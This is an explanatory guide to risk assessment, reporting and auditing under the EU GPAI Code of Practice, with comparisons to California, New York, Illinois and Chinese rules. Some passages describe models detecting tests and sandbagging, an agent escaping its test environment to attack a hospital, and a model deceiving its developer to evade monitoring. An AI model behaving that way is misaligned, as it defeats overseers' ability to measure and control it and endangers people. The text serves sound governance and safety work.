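An operator must look for risks beyond the four that the Code specifies (weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control). It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. The operator then keeps those that meet the legal definition of systemic risk, meaning they arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant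 impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A risk deserves more attention if the harm would develop faster than people could respond or would be hard to reverse.

The operator must consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities, because all three contribute to risk. A model with moderate hacking ability may pose little risk as a chatbot but much more as an agent that runs in thousands of copies with internet access.

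The main choice is how far to look beyond the four specified risks. Operators often assess only these four because they have tests for them. An operator whose model serves as a companion to millions of lonely people would struggle to justify leaving out mental health. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises developers to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. Companies have also neglected some of the specified risks. CSET cites a review from before the Code took effect, in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

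### Writing scenarios that a test can address

"Cyberattack" is too broad to test, so the operator has to write scenarios that describe who might attack, how, and with what result. The Code leaves the number and detail of these scenarios to the operator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests starting with the worst outcomes, using past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack as a guide. The operator then sets out the steps the attacker must complete and looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers usually fail and where help from a model matters most.

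A hypothetical operator is worried that small groups with little expertise will try to shut down a hospital network. Such a group has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 10% chance of gaining control of the central systems, then a 10% chance of staying unnoticed long enough to do serious damage. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. If the model raises the chance of gaining control from 10% to 16%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%, so the operator knows to test that step.

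Choosing the attacker is the most important decision in a scenario. According to the Forum, companies' cyber thresholds focus on people with little skill and generally don't mention expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. An operator that writes scenarios only about beginners may conclude that a model is safe when it would save an intelligence agency months of work. Loss of control needs a different kind of scenario because there may be no attacker. This scenario should describe what access the model would have, what it might do with it and why people might fail to stop it.

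### Evidence that does not depend on the model

The operator needs to know what would happen without its model before it can estimate what the model adds. For this, the Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts, and interviews with experts and members of the public. In the hospital example, the operator might estimate from incident records and interviews with investigators that about 200 groups a year make a serious attempt and that one succeeds.

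The operator must decide whether an attacker "without the model" would use a search engine or a rival company's model. Comparison with a rival's model will usually make the new one look less dangerous. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Forum reports it, counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools, which could include rival models. If every company measures its model against the best one already on sale, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total increase keeps growing. Five releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to attackers' chance of success add 0.5 points in total. Reporting the increase over a search engine as well as over rival models avoids this problem.

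Operators can also wrongly assume that no one has attempted an attack because none is on record. Victims often don't report failed attacks, and many never notice them, so a database of known incidents gives only a minimum number of attempts.

### Testing the model

The Code requires tests of at least state-of-the-art quality, known as model evaluations, and open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. The Forum describes the methods companies use for cyber risks.

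| Method | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of fixed questions or tasks | Knowledge and skills, compared across models | The answers may be in the training data, and strong models may all score near the top |
| Capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a deliberately weak system | Individual hacking skills | The model has a clearer goal than a real attacker would |
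| Cyber range, a simulated network | Planning an attack over many steps | Often no defenders respond |
| Red-teaming by experts | Unexpected abilities and gaps in safeguards | Results depend on the testers' skill and are hard to compare |
| Controlled trial, in which one group has the model and another doesn't | How much the model helps people | Slow, and small effects require many participants |

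No single method is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the operator has to combine several. For the hospital scenario, it might use a cyber range to see whether the model can gain control by itself and a controlled trial to see how much it helps beginners. Some of the information relevant to weapons tests is classified, so testers may have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. They must then argue that success at these tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

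Testers can easily get less out of a model than an attacker would, a problem called under-elicitation. They may test a version that refuses the task, give it too little computing time, or overlook a software fault that makes it fail. Suppose a model completes a task in 10% of its attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 - 0.9^20) of at least one success.

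To prevent under-elicitation, the Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario at drawing out the model's abilities. They must also give the model tools like those it will have in real products. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Anyone checking the assessment can read a sample of the failed attempts. If many ended in a refusal or a crashed program, the score understates what the model can do.

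A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, because test environments tend to be tidier than real ones. It might then hide an ability, which specialists call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk. They can make the environment more realistic, give the model a little extra training on the task to see whether its score jumps, and read its written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. None of these checks is conclusive. For example, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The problem is worst for loss of control, because that assessment depends on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

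It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model fails in all 50 runs of a test, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to the tools and methods the testers used, and someone may later find a better method.

The operator must also test its safeguards, including against people trying to defeat them. The Code requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more the release decision depends on it. The Forum reports that developers often test before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. Comparing the first two results shows how much of the model's dangerous ability the safeguards block, and the last test catches changes from late training.

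### Estimating likelihood and severity

The operator can express its estimate of the risk in words, as a matrix ("unlikely" and "high impact", for instance) or in numbers. The hospital example shows how a numerical estimate works:

200 attempts x 0.5% = 1.0 success a year without the model

200 attempts x 0.8% = 1.6 successes a year with it

1.6 - 1.0 = 0.6 successes a year attributable to the model

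If safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, 0.06 successes a year remain. But safeguards don't work on a stolen copy. Assume that if someone steals the weights, every attacker can use them without safeguards for the whole year. The total is then:

(1 - chance of theft) x 0.06 + chance of theft x 0.6

| Successes a year attributable to the model | No theft | 5% chance of theft | 20% chance of theft |
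|---|---|---|---|
| Through the operator's service | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| Through a stolen copy | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.087 | 0.168 |
| Share from theft | 0% | 34% | 71% |

If the chance of theft is 5%, the model causes about one additional successful attack every eleven or twelve years, and theft accounts for a third of the risk. If the chance of theft is 20%, the model causes one about every six years, mostly through theft. The assumption about theft overstates the risk if the thief keeps the copy private or steals it late in the year, but it also understates the risk because attackers could keep using a stolen copy for years.

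The operator then has to estimate severity. Suppose nine in ten successful attacks cost €1 million and one in ten costs €1 billion. The average is about €101 million, so at 0.087 successful attacks a year, the expected annual damage is almost €9 million. Nearly all of that damage comes from the rare large attacks, so an assessment that covers only typical attacks would miss it.

Nobody can measure these inputs well:

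- **Attempts.** The operator can count the misuse it detects on its own service, but not the attempts it misses or those made elsewhere. A capable model might also attract people who would otherwise never have tried.
- **Added success.** A controlled trial would need about 11,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. Testing only the bottleneck, where the chance rises from 10% to 16%, would take about 490 per group. That is more feasible, but the participants would be volunteers in a simulation rather than criminals attacking a hospital.
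- **Safeguards.** The 90% figure could be far off. The cost of defeating safeguards differs more than a hundredfold between leading models, according to Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*. A new jailbreak could also make a good estimate obsolete overnight.
- **Theft.** There are too few known cases to calculate a yearly rate.

A single estimate does not show this uncertainty. Suppose experts consider it plausible that there are 100 to 400 attempts a year, that the model raises the success rate by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, that safeguards remove 70% to 99% of the added risk, and that the chance of theft is 1% to 20%. The most favourable values give about 0.002 added successes a year, and the least favourable give about 1.6, roughly 800 times as many. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes, so the operator can have a computer draw thousands of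 random combinations and report the range that contains 90% of the results.

The risk assessment should also identify which input matters most. In this example, it is the added success. Changing it alone moves the total from 0.029 to 0.26, with the chance of theft at 5% and the other inputs at their original values. More research on that input would improve the estimate more than research on any other.

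### Acceptance criteria and the safety margin

For each of the four specified risks, the Code requires the operator to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The operator may add other measures, such as risk estimates, and may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. The operator must also judge whether the combined risk is acceptable, since risks that are tolerable separately may be unacceptable together.

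Companies word their tiers differently. In the Forum's list of cyber thresholds from January 2026, Microsoft has four levels. At the lowest, a model can help collect public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan an attack. At the highest, it meaningfully helps someone with little skill find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-resourced expert develop new, effective strategies against well-defended targets. Meta describes outcomes instead, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company.

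Many of these thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which the Forum acknowledges companies have to interpret using their own judgement. An operator can reduce this ambiguity by tying each tier to a test result. The invented operator might decide that its model reaches the next tier if beginners who use it are at least five percentage points more likely to gain control of the central systems. The rise from 10% to 16% would then move the model to the next tier.

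Suppose the operator also set a limit of 0.1 attributable successes a year. Its estimate of 0.087 is under that limit, but the Code requires a safety margin to allow for the model improving after the tests, errors in the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. If the operator accepts only half the limit, or 0.05, the model fails.

The operator can use this calculation to decide whether to improve its security or its safeguards. Perfect security would still leave a risk of 0.06, so the operator has to improve its safeguards. If the safeguards removed 97% of the added risk instead of 90%, the total would fall to 0.047 and the model would pass. If the chance of theft were 20%, however, even perfect safeguards would leave a risk of 0.12, and the operator would have to improve its security first.

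The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider. An operator whose previous estimates were wrong by a factor of three needs a margin larger than a factor of two. In the hospital example, where the plausible values span a factor of several hundred, halving the limit provides little protection.

Acceptance criteria are of little use if an operator sets them after seeing the result. But when the Code appeared in July 2025, CSET reported that almost none of the companies seemed to have defined acceptable-risk thresholds. The Code requires an operator to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The operator can change the framework later, but it must record each change with a date and an explanation.

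Anyone checking the assessment should compare the dates when the operator set or changed its limits with the dates of the test results. An operator that raised a limit the week after a model exceeded it needs a strong justification. Operators could also get around a limit by switching to an easier test, so they should fix the test, the scoring method and the limit at the same time.

### Numerical estimates or capability thresholds

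The Forum prefers capability thresholds for cyber risk. It accepts that numerical risk thresholds measure risk more directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are so complex and uncertain. Capability thresholds are easier to measure and a better guide to risk than training compute. The Forum's member companies would also rather not publish the number of attacks they expect to cause, but the 800-fold range in the hospital example supports the Forum's doubts about numerical thresholds, whatever the companies' motives.

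Numbers are also easy to adjust. An operator whose estimate is 0.11 when the limit is 0.1 could pass by reducing its assumed number of attempts from 200 to 180, and nobody could prove that 180 was wrong.

Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that a capability threshold doesn't show how much harm to expect. A model with the same test scores is much more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only a thousand vetted customers can. Whoever sets a capability threshold also judges how much harm is tolerable, and stating that judgement as a number lets others see and challenge it. Numbers can also be added together, unlike ratings such as "moderate" and "high", which helps an operator judge the combined risk.

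The disagreement is mainly about whether a rough number improves a decision or gives it false authority, and that depends on the decision. An estimate this uncertain is a poor choice as the only test for releasing a model, but it is much more useful for comparing protective measures, because some of the uncertainty cancels out. For example, if safeguards remove 90% of the added risk and the chance of theft is 5%, theft accounts for 34% of the remaining risk whether there are 50 attempts a year or 5,000.

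An operator can therefore use capability thresholds to decide when it needs stronger protection, and numerical estimates to decide which protection to adopt. The Code allows this combination. The Forum also recommends a mixed approach, in which the operator uses training compute as a first warning and then compares the model's test results with those of a reference model.

### Deciding whether to proceed

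The Code's rule against proceeding while the risk is unacceptable covers development and use as well as release. An operator may have to delay release, limit who may use the model, or withdraw a model already on the market. Barrett and colleagues recommend deciding whether to proceed before each major stage of development or investment, when changing course is cheaper than just before a launch. They also cite NIST's advice that when a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them.

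A company that has announced a release date and promised revenue to investors will find it hard to stop the release. The Code addresses this partly by dividing responsibilities. An operator can show that it has divided them properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk assessment doesn't also run research or product development. That executive still needs the authority to delay a launch.

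The operator must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. The hypothetical operator might write that its decision holds only if safeguards remove at least 97% of the added risk and the chance of theft is no higher than 5%. These details go into the model report, and outside evaluators may test some of them.

### What triggers a new assessment

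An operator has to repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. This can happen for several reasons:

- One of the conditions it recorded has come about.
- The model has gained abilities through further training, new tools or more computing time for each answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
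- Better testing methods, or new evidence about the old ones, suggest that the original results were wrong.

An operator that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before releasing the new version, but it doesn't have to repeat parts that are still appropriate. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a stronger one within a month, or qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

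To qualify, a model must present no scenarios materially different from the reference model's, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. This spares operators from repeating expensive work for a minor variant. However, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference without a full assessment. The operator must only have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, which is a much weaker check than a full assessment.

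A certain amount of additional training compute or the addition of a new tool might trigger the lighter tests between full assessments. After release, the operator also monitors user feedback, incident reports and public forums, and can use this information to correct its original estimate. If the hypothetical operator detects 100 serious attempts in the first three months, the yearly total is probably at least 400, twice what it assumed. This doubles its estimate, so the model no longer meets the limit.

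### China's question banks and pass rates

China's assessment for public services relies much more on fixed tests. The national standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. The standard also sets the sizes of the question banks and the share of output that must be acceptable. The pass marks given below for refusals come from a summary by Tech Jack Solutions.

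| Test | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | Bank of 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled outputs contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At most 5% refused |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
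| Training data checked automatically | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Operators must update the question banks at least once a month and have a procedure for reassessing the service after important model updates. The test of questions the model should answer has no direct equivalent in the Code. It is a good idea because, without it, an operator could pass the refusal test with a model that refuses almost everything.

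A pass rate measures how one version of a model responded to one sample of questions. It takes little effort to produce, an inspector can repeat the test, and an operator can use the result to check whether an update made the model worse. However, it is less precise than it looks. A model that refuses 94% of forbidden questions should fail the 95% test, but with a sample of 300 it has a little over a one-in-four chance of passing. If the operator could draw a new sample after each failure, the model would have about a 62% chance of passing within three attempts.

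A pass rate also doesn't distinguish minor failures from disastrous ones. A model that gives 15 mildly offensive answers gets the same score as one that gives 15 answers useful to a terrorist. The rate doesn't predict how often ordinary users will see harmful content, because the questions are deliberately difficult. It also doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve by rephrasing a refused question a hundred times.

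Operators can raise a model's test score by training it on the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. If the same questions appear in the final test, the model may have learned those answers without becoming safer in general. Monthly updates reduce this problem if the new questions differ in substance from the old ones. The Code, by contrast, lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid.

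The Chinese standard also tests for different dangers from those in the Code. None of its 31 categories specifically covers helping people build weapons or attack computer networks, or a model escaping its operator's control, although some broader categories could include dangerous instructions. A model could pass every test in the table and still present all four of the Code's specified risks. An operator that sells in both markets can use its Chinese refusal results as evidence about its safeguards, but it still has to find out what the model can do without those safeguards.

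## Reporting the results and having them checked

After assessing a model, an operator has to report what it found. Under the EU's Code, it reports mainly in confidence to the AI Office, while California and New York depend more on what the operator publishes. In all three places, the operator writes a framework describing how it handles risk in general and a separate report on each model.

### The safety and security framework

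According to Samwald and colleagues, a framework under the Code contains the operator's limits for acceptable risk, the protections it would need at each capability tier, and the points in development at which it runs lighter tests. The operator must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. The AI Office can compare that estimate with the operator's security plans. If the operator expects to reach the next tier in 18 months, but the protections for that tier depend on a building that will take three years to construct, the protections won't be ready in time.

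Every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework, the operator checks whether its procedures are still suitable. It also lists each time it failed to follow them and explains why. An outside auditor can start from that list, and has some reason to be suspicious if it is empty and the operator released several models during the year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer decides how much to promise on each topic, but it must keep its promises. New York requires the same ten topics.

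An operator covered by both the EU and the American rules can write one document for all of them. METR (2025) drew up an outline that arranges the Code's requirements under headings such as record keeping, public documentation and readiness for serious incidents. The operator could start from that outline and check the result against the ten American topics.

### Reports on each model

In the EU model report, the operator explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It gives all relevant test results and describes how it ran and scored each test and what access it gave the testers. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The operator also describes its security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give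 less detail.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office could receive it on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the operator to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the operator must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results. The report therefore differs from a licence application, which a regulator decides on before the product is sold.

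California's transparency report is much shorter. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. If it used none, it can comply by saying so. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model.

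Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but an operator may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. They can alert the state to risks before a model is released, when the transparency report is not yet due. Because the duty covers only "any assessment", an operator that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarise. The state would have to notice that a summary was missing and check whether the operator had committed to an assessment in its framework.

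New York requires similar summaries every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also renew their disclosure statements every two years and pay a share of the programme's running costs. An operator that fails to correct false information in a statement faces the same daily fine as an operator that doesn't file one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

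### Deadlines and incident reports

The table lists the main deadlines in the three sets of rules. New York's apply from 1 January 2027.

| Document | Rules | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | EU Code | AI Office | Within 5 business days of confirming it or an update |
| Framework | California, New York | Public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
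| Model report | EU Code | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated model report | EU Code | AI Office | At least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions; any update within 5 business days of confirming it |
| Transparency report | California, New York | Public | By deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risk from internal use | California | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
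| Summary of risk from internal use | New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Every 3 months |
| Disclosure statement | New York | Same office | Every 2 years |
| Incident: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
| Incident: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | EU Code | As above | 5 days |
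| Incident: death | EU Code | As above | 10 days |
| Incident: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | EU Code | As above | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident | New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Critical safety incident | California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California, New York | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
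| Follow-up incident reports | EU Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Every 4 weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |

One event can trigger several of these deadlines. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital's network, a patient is injured, and the event qualifies under all three sets of rules. At 9 a.m. on 4 March 2027, the operator finds strong evidence that its model was responsible. If patients are still in danger, the operator must alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 5 March. The EU report is due on 6 March if the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption to the hospital's operation, or on 9 March if it was only a serious breach. New York's report is due by 9 a.m. on 7 March and California's by 19 March.

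The operator's first EU report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, and the response so far, but the root cause analysis can come later. The two states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An operator that prepares the EU report first will have most of what it needs for the state reports. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less inclined to delay.

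California also requires a report in one situation where nobody has been hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, this counts as a critical safety incident when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Containment staff need to know the legal definition because they are likely to see such an event first.

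All these deadlines depend on what the operator knows. The EU's starts when the operator becomes aware of its model's involvement, California's when it discovers the incident, and New York's when it determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline while reporting months after the event. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and none of these deadlines would have started before then. The New York State Senate describes prompt reporting as the way for government to monitor emerging risks, but a short deadline achieves this only if the operator also has to look for incidents. Under the Code, operators must do so by reviewing sources such as police reports, the news media and social media, and must tell users and other companies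 how to report incidents to them.

### What the public version may leave out

The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, and the model report may be redacted only where national security law requires it. The public receives only summaries, which signatories publish "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove details that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

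In California, an operator may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require the operator to routinely send the full version to the state, so an official who suspects that a redaction hides a weakness has to ask for it, whereas the AI Office would already have it.

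Incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The public will learn how common incidents are, but customers won't be able to use the summary to choose a safer supplier.

Some secrecy is necessary because a list of the requests that get past a model's filters would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of people who tested the model, how long they had, or whether the operator changed its limits. An operator that redacts these facts is more likely to be protecting its reputation than preventing attacks.

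### Who answers for the work inside the company

Someone at the company has to be accountable for the content of these reports. Commitment 8 of the Code divides this responsibility into four parts. Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that the AI Office will presume adequate if it suits the risks.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
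| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking how the owners manage the risks | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the system works | The head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

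The head of research is accountable for the risk because their decisions create it. If only the risk officer were accountable, the head of research could treat safety as someone else's job. The risk officer provides a second opinion, and the internal auditor checks that both have done their work. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler arrangement, with one board member responsible for oversight.

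An operator can adopt this division without it affecting any decision. The Code doesn't expressly give the risk officer a veto, so the head of research might overrule an unfavourable assessment and never tell the board. An operator can prevent this by sending every such disagreement to the board committee before release. Anyone checking the arrangement could ask for the minutes of the last disputed release. If there has never been a dispute, they should find out whether the risk officer has ever recommended a delay.

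The people responsible also need staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that must borrow chips from the research department can't test a model thoroughly when research is busy. The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture. Its suggested signs include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 and recommends what operators should do first. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for them. It also relates the Code's requirements to good practice in other safety-critical industries. An operator can use the checklist to find gaps before the AI Office does, but completing it won't show that the risk officer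 has any real influence.

Employees can also reveal what a report leaves out. California bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain colleagues. The term includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a false test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's act has no such protection.

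### Independent evaluators under the EU Code

Signatories must have their models tested by independent outside evaluators as well as by their own staff. The evaluators examine how capable and controllable the model is with respect to a particular systemic risk, and they follow the same quality rules as the internal team. They need expertise in that risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. The operator, not the evaluators, decides whether to release the model. It compares their results with its own acceptance limits and explains in the model report how the results affected its decision.

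The evaluators must have adequate access, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and its internal calculations. Without the evaluators' express permission, the operator may not store or analyse their test runs, because it could learn the questions and train the next model to answer them well. Evaluators control the publication of their findings. The operator includes any available reports from them in its model report, subject to confidentiality.

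The Code doesn't specify who pays the evaluators, but the operator will normally do so because it appoints them and must supply their resources. The Code's definition of "independent external" rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the operator, but doesn't cap the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one operator. An evaluator with yearly revenue of €10 million would find it hard to claim independence if €4 million came from one operator, but would have a much better case if the amount were €200,000. Operators could make independence easier to judge by stating the share in the model report.

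There are two exemptions. The first applies if the operator can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The operator must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which should mean a larger safety margin.

The other exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but small changes can add up. If an operator compares each model with the one before, and each scores half a point higher on a test of dangerous skills, ten releases add five points. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders tested would avoid this. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the operator has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the newer model could meanwhile stay on sale without an outside test.

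Outside security checks remain optional for an operator with adequate in-house expertise, which is a significant gap. An outside evaluator might thoroughly test the model and its safeguards without anyone independent checking the operator's estimate of the chance of theft.

### Illinois's audits and two Californian proposals

Tam reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 to check whether operators comply with the law. Like California's law, Illinois's relies on the operator's framework for most of its substance, so many of the auditor's criteria will come from a document the operator wrote. The audit is therefore better suited to showing that an operator broke its commitments than to showing that those commitments were too weak.

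A proper audit requires the unredacted framework, the original test records, interviews with the staff who ran the tests, and enough access to confirm that the security controls in the framework exist. Operators should write this access into the contract and expect to pay for the audit, as companies do for audits of their accounts. A first audit in 2028 will depend on records from earlier months, so an operator that starts keeping them only when the auditor arrives will have few to show.

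California's legislature has considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each organisation would propose its own plan for reducing risk, so the tests, the criteria and the auditor's access would depend on which organisation the developer chose. If developers paid for certification, the organisations would have a commercial reason to make theirs the easiest to get. A lenient certificate would also make it harder for victims to win their claims.

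AB 1405, introduced the same year, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help operators find auditors and make it harder for discredited auditors to keep working unnoticed. The bill wouldn't create a general duty to be audited or define a safe model, so it would work best alongside a requirement like Illinois's.

### How outside checks fail

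When an operator chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Without lying, the auditor can accept a narrow scope, give the operator the benefit of the doubt or describe a serious fault as an "opportunity for improvement". The operator can also interview several auditors and hire the one that seems least demanding.

A regulator could choose the auditor instead and pay it from a common fund. New York already charges large developers to cover the cost of running its programme, and a state could collect audit fees in a similar way. Operators would lose some control over cost and timing, and the regulator would need staff who can recognise a good auditor. A cheaper option is to make operators change auditors every few years, but each new auditor would have to learn the company's systems, and more outsiders would know how its defences work.

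Auditors may also check only documents, not the systems they describe. Anthropic's yearly review of its procedures, for example, does not test its protections. Small samples can miss problems too. If a tenth of a model's attempts at a test failed because the program crashed, five random samples would have only about a 41% chance (1 - 0.9^5) of including one of those failures, while thirty would have about a 96% chance. The AI Office would be wise to use its power to ask for more samples whenever a release depends heavily on one result.

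An audit is even better if the auditors repeat some of the work, for example by rerunning an important test, searching for unlisted copies of the weights or trying to reach the internet from a sealed test machine. This takes more time and computing power, and it gives outsiders access that a spy would value. The operator can reduce that danger by having auditors work on its premises with its equipment, but it can then more easily watch what they do. The auditors should therefore choose the tests themselves and keep their own record of the results.

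Even a thorough audit means little without criteria for passing it. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Under such a law, a company that promises to test every model each quarter and misses a test has broken its promise, while a company that promises to test "as appropriate" and does very little has not. An auditor who checks compliance would criticise the first company and pass the second, so the audit would encourage companies to promise less.

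Minimum standards for frameworks would correct this. A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would have the state's new office set them to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The office would need technical staff to write the standards and keep them current. Companies could cite a pass as proof of safety even if the standards were too low, and auditors might spend their time on measures that no longer matter if the standards were too detailed.

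There may also be too few people qualified to do this work. Suppose ten operators each release four models a year, each model needs outside tests for four risks, and each test takes five people 20 working days. The tests would take 16,000 person-days a year, or about 73 full-time specialists working 220 days each. If half the releases fell in the same quarter, the industry would need about 145 specialists for that quarter. Few people have both expertise in a field such as biological weapons and experience testing AI models, and operators can usually pay them more than evaluators can.

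Operators can ease the shortage by booking evaluators early and sharing test methods and equipment, which the Code encourages. Governments could employ evaluators directly, but they would be hiring from the same small group. Training more people is the lasting solution, but it takes years. Until then, it makes sense to reserve outside evaluators for models with new dangerous abilities and for releases that depend on a single safeguard, and to let internal teams handle minor variants.

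## Comparison with security rules for critical infrastructure

Governments have regulated security at power stations, chemical plants and defence contractors for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines that experience for lessons for AI. This RAND study is separate from RAND's 2024 report on security levels. It draws on case studies of US compliance regimes (the study gives the number as seven, but its overview lists eight) and on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025.

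The study concludes that a regime needs clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and a lead body with enough authority, staff and expertise. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. No single design was best for every industry.

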